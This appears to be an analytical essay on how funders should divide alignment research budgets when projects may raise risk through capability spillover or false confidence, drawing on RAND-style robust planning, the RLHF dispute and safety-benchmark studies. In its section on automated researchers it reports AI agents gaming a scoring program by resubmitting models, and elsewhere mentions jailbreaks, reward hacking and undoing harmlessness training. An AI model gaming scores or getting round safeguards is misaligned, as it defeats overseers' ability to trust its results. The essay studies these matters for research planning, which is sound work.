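# Choosing alignment research portfolios when some projects may increase risk

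## The funding decision and what is unknown about it

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or to check whether they do. Charities, governments and AI companies pay for it, and the largest charitable funder expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. Each funder divides its budget among projects, and that division is its portfolio. Choosing a portfolio is hard in any science because nobody can foresee results. It is harder in alignment because some projects may make the world more dangerous, and informed people disagree about which ones. Planners of water supplies, flood defenses and power stations have long faced similar gaps in their knowledge, and over the past two decades they have developed methods for making decisions despite them.

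*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes some of the first grants from the Alignment Project, a program run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The funded work varies widely. In one purely theoretical project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the mathematics of incentives and information to study how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users and what rules should apply to it once it is in use. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimizers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to steer.

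Safety tests make up a large part of the rest. Open Philanthropy (2025), since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas it wanted to fund and starred its favorites. One starred area was jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A typical project in this area tries jailbreaks on a model and counts how often they work.

### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is by far the biggest funder. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization under Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment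 research. The yearly totals also cover security work and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), so only part of the money goes to alignment research in the strict sense.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer funder. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Outsiders can't yet tell how much goes to each area because, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the foundation had not published a list of recipients by November 1.

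The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for wealthy donors, chiefly the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million after its 2025 round. For 2026, it estimated $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds. According to Manifund, the main round alone came to $63.13 million across 115 grants, with Tallinn funding $34.10 million and Moskovitz funding the rest.

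The UK program, the Alignment Project, is small by comparison. It has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and makes grants of up to £1 million each, occasionally more. It is the only one of these funds whose whole budget goes to alignment research. The program received more than 800 applications for its first round, and UK AISI and its reviewers chose 60.

AI companies also do alignment research in-house, where computing power limits the work as much as money does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a rare figure, estimating that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development. The estimate covers a single week, July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Anthropic's compute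 spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If half of that went on research, 6 percent of that half would be about $300 million in three months, more than Coefficient Giving's average quarter. This rough calculation suggests that companies may make the larger portfolio decisions themselves, out of public view.

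Adding up all these sums would count some money twice, since OpenAI pays into the UK fund and Moskovitz funds two of the others. Much more money may also be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

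Few people make these choices, and they make them quickly. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and the organization approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from the same organization, estimated that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in their first year. A funder has to either fit an elaborate planning method into this schedule or use it earlier, when setting overall strategy.

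### Projects of unknown sign

A project has an unknown sign when informed people disagree about whether its overall effect is helpful or harmful. Funding such a project could pay for damage, whereas funding one that is sure to do some good, even if no one knows how much, can at worst waste the money. Leaving the money unspent therefore becomes a serious option when the sign is in doubt.

The Stanford optimizer project, for example, aims to make training predictable, which could perhaps help a lab steer it away from bad outcomes. The project will also examine whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. If it can, anyone building a powerful model could use the new design, including people with no interest in the safety work. The grant may still help on balance, but that depends on who adopts each result and how soon, which cannot be known from the grant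 application.

Alignment research can do harm in two ways. One is capability spillover, in which some of a project's results make AI systems more powerful or bring powerful systems sooner. The other is false confidence, a belief that a system is safer than it is, strong enough to change what developers or governments do.

Funders already face such cases. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organizers set up a panel of outside organizations to advise on grants where, in their words, "the balance of potential positive and negative impacts is in live debate". They consulted it on 30 to 35 proposals, according to Manifund, and each member could answer positive or negative, or abstain. That is roughly one disputed proposal for every three or four grants the main round recommended. Some of the disputed proposals may have been for advocacy or policy work, which the fund also supports, so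 the ratio for alignment research alone could be lower.

Whether a project raises or lowers risk can also depend on a technical assumption that few people would think to argue about. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modeled a single AI company that splits its computing power among paying customers, safety research and capability research (work that makes its models stronger). Suppose the company moves some computing power from capability research to safety research. Its models then improve more slowly, so it spends more months at each level of capability. This shift raises the total danger if danger builds up month by month while a risky model is in use and the company learns nothing from the safety research. It lowers the total danger if all the danger comes from the steps up to stronger models and the company does learn something from the research.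 Between these two cases is a range where the answer depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

An insurer who covers house fires faces risk in the technical sense, because the possible outcomes are clear and past records give their probabilities. Under uncertainty, the outcomes may still be clear, but no record gives the probabilities, so a planner has to rely on judgment. Under deep uncertainty, the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Some economists use the term more narrowly. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on models that combine the economy and the climate, uses it only for cases where nobody can assign a particular probability distribution. The wider definition suits research funding better, because alignment funders disagree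 about all three.

The right model is in dispute because nobody knows how today's research carries over to later systems. UK AISI cautions that methods that work on current systems may fail on more capable ones. A funder who expects current training methods to carry over will value a project that improves them much more than a funder who doesn't, even if both agree on every result the project has produced so far.

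The probabilities are no better known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will match people at most work. The latest large expert survey in the review, from 2023, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave dates in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies gave one to four years. Differing definitions explain only part of the spread. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

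Funders disagree about values, including whether faster AI progress is bad, and more data about a project would not settle that disagreement. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits, off-switches and other restrictions on AI. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also funds AI safety research, but according to Manifund, more of its AI money goes to beneficial uses and to accelerating capabilities. If a project made models both safer and more capable, Tallinn would have reason to count the added capability against it, while the Schmidts would have reason to count it in the project's favor.

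### Planning from a forecast and testing against many futures

Planners usually predict and then act. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments prepare for AI dangers this way, ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for those ranked highest. This works when the ranking is right and the event takes the expected form. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but when a pandemic came, the UK had not prepared for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

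An alternative to relying on a forecast starts with a list of the unknowns. A future is one complete set of assumptions about them, from which a planner can calculate a portfolio's result. One future might combine early arrival of powerful AI, large spillover from safety research into AI capabilities, and reliable safety tests. Another might differ only in that the tests mislead. A planner who trusts a forecast picks the portfolio with the best result in the most likely future, or the best average result when futures are weighted by probability. A planner without a trusted forecast can instead set a minimum standard, such as not raising the overall danger, and look for a robust portfolio, meaning one that meets the standard in as many different kinds of future as possible.

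The planner proposes a portfolio, uses a computer to calculate its result in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and studies those in which the result falls below the minimum acceptable level. The planner then either accepts the weakness or changes the portfolio and repeats the process. Ordinary sensitivity analysis also varies the assumptions to see whether a conclusion holds, but it usually stops before the redesign.

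A robust portfolio will often do worse in the most likely future than one tailored to that future. The strictest form of robustness, choosing the plan with the best worst case, often gives results that are too conservative, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*. A funder who applied it to projects that might either reduce or increase risk could easily end up funding nothing.

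The methods also depend on probabilities more than their advocates sometimes suggest. If every future counts equally, whoever chooses which futures to list also sets their weights. Mengesha and colleagues concede this about their own work. They cite a set of 15 scenarios that the US government used for emergency planning, 12 of which were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed toward terrorism too. Similarly, an alignment funder who filled a list with futures in which safety tests mislead would get a portfolio with very few safety tests.

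### From RAND to AI policy

The modern methods come largely from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in California. In 1993 Steven Bankes argued there for "exploratory modeling", in which an analyst runs a computer model under many assumptions to see what follows from each. Robust Decision Making, a method that tests plans in thousands of futures and revises them where they fail, grew out of *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 book by Bankes, Robert Lempert and Steven Popper. In 2007 David Groves and Lempert added a technique for finding the conditions that matter most across those runs. Meanwhile, the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim had developed info-gap theory, which measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan stops being good enough.

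Water and climate planners took up the methods early. In 2012, the economist Iverson applied regret analysis, which compares each choice with the best one available in the same future, to a standard climate-economy model. In 2013, hydrologists used info-gap theory to plan water supplies, and Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a method for making staged plans with agreed points for changing course. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) still cites both. According to Mengesha and colleagues, monitoring conditions and adapting to them has since shaped Dutch flood protection and American defense planning and bank supervision. In 2025, Jeremy Mangin and colleagues used robust decision-making to evaluate state support for nuclear power in the UK, a study that Mengesha cites in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety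 policies* (2026).

Proposals to bring this way of planning to AI policy have multiplied in 2026. Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to stop debating when powerful AI will arrive, prepare for a range of futures, and decide in advance which events should make them reopen the plan. One example is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Their advice is general, and they tested no particular plan.

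Mengesha and colleagues ran a pilot. They drew up 28 crisis scenarios, from engineered pathogens to loss of control over an AI system, and listed 65 abilities a government might need in response. They then began rating how useful each ability would be in each scenario. Most of the decision rules they tried put the same abilities near the top, chiefly mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If this result holds up, a government could start on those abilities before deciding how cautious it wants to be. The evidence is thin because the team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 abilities, none more than twice, and supplied the ratings itself. The method also produces only a ranking, which the team acknowledges does not show how to allocate resources, and a funder needs to know that.

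Gan comes closest to a funding decision. The paper considers 13 versions of how safety research might work and looks for the fixed division of computing power that minimizes the largest regret across them. Regret here is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than a fully informed planner could achieve from the same menu of options. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capability, not knowing which version is true hardly matters, because the chosen division has a regret of at most 0.28 percentage points. With this capability spillover, the largest regret in the main case is 5.90 points. Learning in advance whether spillover occurs would remove that regret, while learning whether safety research is weakly productive would not reduce it at all.

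The danger levels in the model are assumptions, so the numbers deserve little weight. The ordering is more interesting, since it suggests that a funder might gain more from learning which projects spill over than which work best. But Gan treats safety research as a single activity that builds a single stock of knowledge, which can only lower the danger. A funder therefore cannot use the model to compare one alignment project with another, and the model does not account for research that misleads people about how safe a system is. Nobody appears to have published a worked case in which a funder, or an analyst working for one, used any of these methods to divide a budget among alignment projects.

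## How alignment research can speed up dangerous capabilities

Capability spillover can happen even when researchers make no mistakes, because a method that gets a model to do what people want often also gets more useful work out of it.

The most familiar way alignment research can speed up dangerous capabilities is by making AI products more profitable. For example, a company develops a training method that makes its model follow instructions and stop giving offensive answers. Customers find the new model more useful and pay for it. This attracts investors, the company and its rivals buy more chips and hire more engineers, and the next, stronger model arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. This can happen even if the safety method adds no new abilities, as long as it fixes the problems that kept customers away.

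Engineers can also apply insights into how models work directly to the design of the next model. If researchers learn why training settles on one solution instead of another, engineers can use the finding to make training faster, as could happen with the Stanford optimizer project. Even experiments meant to demonstrate a danger carry this risk. To imitate a future system's dangerous behavior convincingly, a small model may need some of the same features that make that system capable, so its builders may learn something about how to build the real system.

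A third way alignment research can speed up dangerous capabilities is by producing tools that automate research. An AI agent that reads papers, writes training code, runs experiments and keeps whatever scores best can be used for any goal that can be scored. A lab might build the agent to make models more honest, then replace the honesty test with a programming test and use the same agent to make models better at programming.

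### A break-even rule

Spillover alone doesn't make a project harmful, because the same project also produces safety progress. A simple rule compares the two. Let *a* be the months of safety progress that the project adds, meaning the time the field would otherwise have needed to get that far. Let *t* be the number of months by which the project's results bring powerful AI forward, and *c* the share of this speed-up that would not have happened anyway. The project helps only if

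*a* > *ct*

A hypothetical project adds 6 months of safety progress, and half of its speed-up of powerful AI would have come from other labs anyway, so *c* is 0.5. If the results bring powerful AI forward by 4 months, 2 of those months are due to the project, for a net gain of 4 months. If they bring it forward by 20 months, 10 are due to the project, for a net loss of 4 months. The project breaks even at a speed-up of 12 months.

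The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can observe *t* or *c*, even afterward. The safety benefit is at least as hard to estimate, because most of the ways a project might help lie in the future. A researcher who wants to believe that a project is worthwhile can therefore nearly always choose estimates that support that belief.

The rule also treats every month of safety work as equal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, disagrees because some research cannot be done in parallel. A thousand people can test the behavior of today's models at the same time, but a new theory may require one person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. The next advance may then have to wait for students who learned those concepts from the start.

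In Soares's toy model, aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the slow pieces. A project that brings AI forward by 2 years leaves only 24, which is too few to finish them. The project would be fatal even if it completed all 900 person-years of the other work.

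The break-even rule gives the wrong answer here. With *t* at 24 months and *c* at 1, any project passes if it adds more than 24 months of safety progress, and finishing nine-tenths of all the necessary research would surely do that. Counting only progress on whatever is delaying the field fixes the rule. In Soares's case, that progress is zero, so the project fails.

Soares's conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. Losing 2 years is decisive only if the time available falls between 25 and 27 years. With 40 years, the work could still finish after losing 2, and with 10, the slow pieces would not finish anyway. The forecasts described earlier, from company leaders' one to four years to the expert survey's median of 2047, all leave less than 25 years. Taken literally, the model therefore implies that alignment is already out of reach without a long delay and that spillover hardly matters.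 The argument is stronger with smaller numbers, although nobody knows how long the longest chain of steps takes. If it takes 3 years and powerful AI is three and a half years away, a speed-up of 8 months would leave too little time to finish.

Some people draw nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents their argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the best humans at every kind of intellectual work, but opposes doing so. The argument is that alignment research may depend on more capable systems, both to study and to use as research assistants. If so, safety researchers could not have made full use of the months lost to spillover, and the loss is smaller than *ct*. Soares replies that few calendar years will remain once such systems exist, however many researchers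 then join the effort. Both sides could be right about different kinds of research. Studying a model's behavior gets easier with a better model, but a theory that needs years of uninterrupted thought is harder to complete when there is less time.

A funder can at least ask what kind of work a project involves. Soares favors theory over most current alignment research, even where the theory might also speed up AI. But Soares concedes that if unusual research speeds up AI at all, it is more likely to do so by a lot, because nobody else was about to make the same discovery.

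### The dispute over training from human feedback

The best-documented argument about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people choose which of a model's answers they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and worked on RLHF there for safety reasons, as a first step toward more ambitious methods. One such method was having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, which would need much of the same machinery. The team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and by January 2023 the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

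That same month, Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that researchers learn more about how a basic method fails by building it than by speculating, and that most people ignore warnings about the flaws of a method nobody has tried. He also argued that the speed-up was small, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have turned to RLHF once it mattered to their profits. In his view, holding RLHF back would also have led people to underestimate what models could do, so investment would have come later and more abruptly. His "wild guess" was that the work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

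The replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* concentrated on ChatGPT. One critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that had caused much less excitement. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic estimated that it led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano credited the free, convenient chat window and improvements in the underlying model more than RLHF. He argued that the public had not noticed how good these models had become, and that some product would soon have shown them.

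Both sides looked for a natural experiment. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a successor trained with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. The critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly that the critic thought it had no commercial future. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, since other models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because OpenAI's two models may have learned from different data and the account of Sydney's training was an outsider's guess.

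Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic counted $200 billion to $500 billion a year as AI investment, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 percent to such a broad total. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The critic also worried that a race among more companies would make AI harder to regulate, a harm that these estimates don't include.

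If the critic's highest figure is right, all of the speed-up is due to RLHF, and nobody else would have developed the method, then the break-even rule requires RLHF to have added a little under four months of safety progress. On Christiano's lowest figure, it requires one week. The size of the safety benefit therefore matters more than settling the last few weeks of disagreement about the speed-up. On that benefit, Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods had not worked well on models like GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. Safety researchers could perhaps have left RLHF to others and spent the time on something else.

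Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if they would not have, the work did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner is itself a difference, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. Under the rule, *c* is 1 in the critic's second case, and a project can still pass if *a* is larger than *t*. The first case is often applied to the harm but not to the benefit. If others would soon have produced the speed-up, they would usually have soon produced the safety benefit too, so *a* should shrink along with *c*.

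### What safety benchmarks measure

Safety and capability are hard to separate by argument, but measuring them might help. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests of how safe a model is, simply rise as models become more capable. If they do, a company can build a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as safety progress, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

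The team used 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It collected scores for 27 base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to answer users. It put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. A model's value on that combination is its capability score. For the chat models, this score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 tests.

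Next, the team ranked the chat models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The team repeated the calculation using training compute (the amount of computation used to train each model) instead of capability score for the 21 chat models whose compute it could estimate.

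| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
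| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
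| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 | −0.67 |

For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82, and the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By these standards, TruthfulQA and ETHICS are hard to tell apart from tests of general ability.

These figures show that more capable models score better on some safety tests. The study did not test whether safety work makes models more capable, which is the spillover that concerns funders. Still, a project whose only goal is a higher TruthfulQA score deserves suspicion, because building a generally better model reliably raises that score. The negative figures are more encouraging for funders. More capable models were more sycophantic, so a project that reduces sycophancy achieves something that ordinary progress would not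 have.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. Calibration research tries to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. Ren and colleagues compared two common calibration measures in chat models and found that one had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy and the other, the Brier score, 0.96. The Brier score works well for comparing two techniques on the same model, but across different models it mostly reflects which model is more accurate. A funder can therefore learn more from before-and-after results on a single model than from a ranking of many models.

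For most topics, the paper also lists plausible arguments for and against the work being distinct from capability research. These arguments predicted the correlations poorly. The team recommends that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures could be different for today's models.

### Automated alignment research

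In 2026, AI agents began doing some alignment research themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the more open-ended problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The experiment cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. After 800 hours of combined work, nine agents had closed 97 percent of the performance gap, where 100 percent means matching a model trained on correct answers.

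Getting good work from a strong model when nobody can supply the right answers is hard to classify as either a safety or a capability advance. It would help people oversee advanced AI, but it would be just as useful to a company that wanted a more powerful product.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the largest test so far, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to work on ten better-known failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the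 result, and all five agents could see the score before trying again. The agents never saw the test questions, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the best method for each failure closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The best methods also improved results on tests the agents had not worked on, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

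The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in price is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

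In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a test covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. In the main study, monitoring caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

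Spillover is a risk because little of this system is specific to safety. Its central loop proposes a method, trains a model, scores it and tries again. The team has published the code, and someone who replaced the safety tests with capability tests would have much of what they needed to automate capability research. However, AI companies have strong reasons to build such agents themselves, so this work may be responsible for only a small share of the speed-up.

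Chen and colleagues warn of a more worrying problem, that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. The agents did well because each attempt took half an hour and produced a score. Some alignment failures may appear only when a model works alone for days, and others have no test yet because nobody has seen them. In terms of the rule, automation could raise *a* for the failures that researchers already know how to measure while raising *t* in all areas. A funder who pays for automation tools could try to offset this by also paying for tests of the failures that have none.

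### Whether alignment has to cost anything

The alignment tax is what developers give up in money, time or capability to build an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Researchers long assumed that the best possible tax was zero. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argues that it could be negative, meaning that the methods that make a model safer would also make it more capable.

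The case for safety methods that also improve the product rests on incentives. Companies are racing to build more powerful systems, so getting them to adopt a safety method that slows them down depends on goodwill or regulation. A method that improves the product needs neither, because a company that ignored it would fall behind. The main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and better at following instructions, and which the leading labs all adopted.

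Part of the disagreement is about what to count. RLHF trains a model to be helpful, which makes it more useful, and to refuse dangerous requests, which may make it slightly less useful. An overall gain in usefulness can therefore hide a loss from training it to refuse. The most important question is whether a safe version of very powerful AI is harder to build than a dangerous one. It could be much harder even if alignment work makes models more useful on average.

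A negative tax is also capability spillover by definition. Wide adoption raises *a*, because a safety method does more good when every company uses it, but the added capability raises *t*. AE Studio's argument is strongest if the race will continue at nearly the same speed whatever safety researchers do, so that *c* is close to zero, and it is weak for a method that speeds up the whole industry.

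The experiments with automated researchers offer some evidence about how much current alignment methods reduce a model's abilities. In an appendix to the web version of the study, Chen and colleagues report how the ten winning methods affected three tests of ability. Scores on general knowledge held steady or rose for eight of the ten methods, and scores on grade-school math did so for seven. But scores on following precise instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's safeguard missed these drops because it could detect only losses larger than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop is statistically reliable, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the methods do weaken this ability. It also suggests that these particular methods do little to speed up capabilities directly, since a method that makes a model less useful is unlikely to attract investors.

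Alignment researchers seem fairly relaxed about their work also advancing capabilities. Most of the roughly 125 surveyed in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) disagreed with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." Most also rejected the idea that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents expected their colleagues to be stricter than those colleagues actually were. The survey team attributes these views to the speed of capability research, which makes respondents doubt that alignment work adds much to it.

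The sample limits what a funder can conclude from this survey. AE Studio, which ran it, recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, and offered a $40 donation to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and 18 percent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organization. AE Studio has described the respondents as grant-funded, but they included staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, companies that gain from more capable models. The wording was also extreme. "Some probability" could mean one in a thousand, so a researcher who would turn down a project with a serious risk of spillover could still disagree with the statement. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, so they probably did not think acceleration was harmless.

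### When a better-aligned model is easier to misuse

The break-even rule assumes that safety progress is always good. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) challenges that assumption. An aligned system, in the narrow technical sense, tries to do what its designers or users want, and those users can include criminals and aspiring dictators. Alignment removes an obstacle to misuse by such people, who could not carry out a long, complicated plan with a system that did not reliably follow it.

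In its purely logical form, the argument is that a fully aligned AI obeys its operators by definition, so successful alignment must increase misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject this because whether misuse increases depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that gave weight to everyone's interests would refuse to help one group dominate the rest. Alignment also comes in degrees, and some degree of it may prevent an AI takeover without making the AI perfectly obedient to its operators.

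Some researchers think that many current alignment techniques involve a trade-off in practice, because the same techniques can also make models more dangerous. RLHF trains models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model a better source of dangerous information, and only the harmlessness training, which a small amount of further training can undo, stops the model from sharing it. Representation engineering changes a model's behavior by altering the patterns of activity inside it. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest, but anyone with the same access can use it to make the model less honest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a variant of RLHF in which a model provides the feedback instead of people, and acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

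How much this matters depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to jailbreak it. Retraining it requires at least a service that lets customers adjust the model, and representation engineering requires access to its internal workings. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can do all three, and people with bad intentions can use every published alignment technique on it.

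The evidence of actual harm is weaker than the argument that harm is possible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies in which access to a language model did not significantly improve people's plans for a biological attack, although AI companies' tests in 2025 found the models more helpful. They worry most about future systems that surpass humans at almost everything, because misusing one successfully even once could be catastrophic. For a funder, the trade-off counts most against projects that simply make models follow instructions more faithfully, and least against work on resisting jailbreaks and on AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing serious damage even if its goals are bad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend both kinds of work, along with better governance, to make aligned AI harder to misuse.

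## How alignment research can create false confidence

Much alignment research checks whether a model is safe, and companies and governments act on the results. A safety test that misses many dangerous models can do harm without making any model more capable, because people who would otherwise have hesitated may trust a dangerous model that passed.

### When a test raises the risk

Imagine a company that has finished training a model and has to decide whether to release it. Let *q* be the chance that the model is dangerous. Without a safety test, the company relies on its general impression of the model and its own caution, and it releases a share *d* of dangerous models. With a test, it releases every model that passes and holds back every model that fails. Some dangerous models pass, and *m* is the share that do. The chance that the company releases a dangerous model is *qd* without the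 test and *qm* with it, so the test helps only if

*m* < *d*

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that without a safety test the company would release a dangerous model half the time. The chance of it releasing a dangerous model is then 5 percent. If the company instead releases any model that passes a test, a test that passes 20 percent of dangerous models cuts this chance to 2 percent, but one that passes 70 percent raises it to 7 percent. The second test's designers could truthfully report that it catches 30 percent of dangerous models, but it does harm because it replaces caution that used to catch 50 percent.

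The value of *q* affects how much a test matters, but not whether it helps. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree on whether a test is worth having. They would still need to know how the company would behave without the test, which the test's designers can't measure in a laboratory.

The rule assumes that a company drops all its old caution once a model passes. If the company stays as cautious as before, and the two checks make unrelated mistakes, 35 percent of dangerous models get through both (70 percent of 50 percent), so even the poor test lowers the risk from 5 percent to 3.5 percent. If the company drops only some of its caution, the poor test still lowers the risk as long as the company releases less than about 71 percent of the dangerous models that pass.

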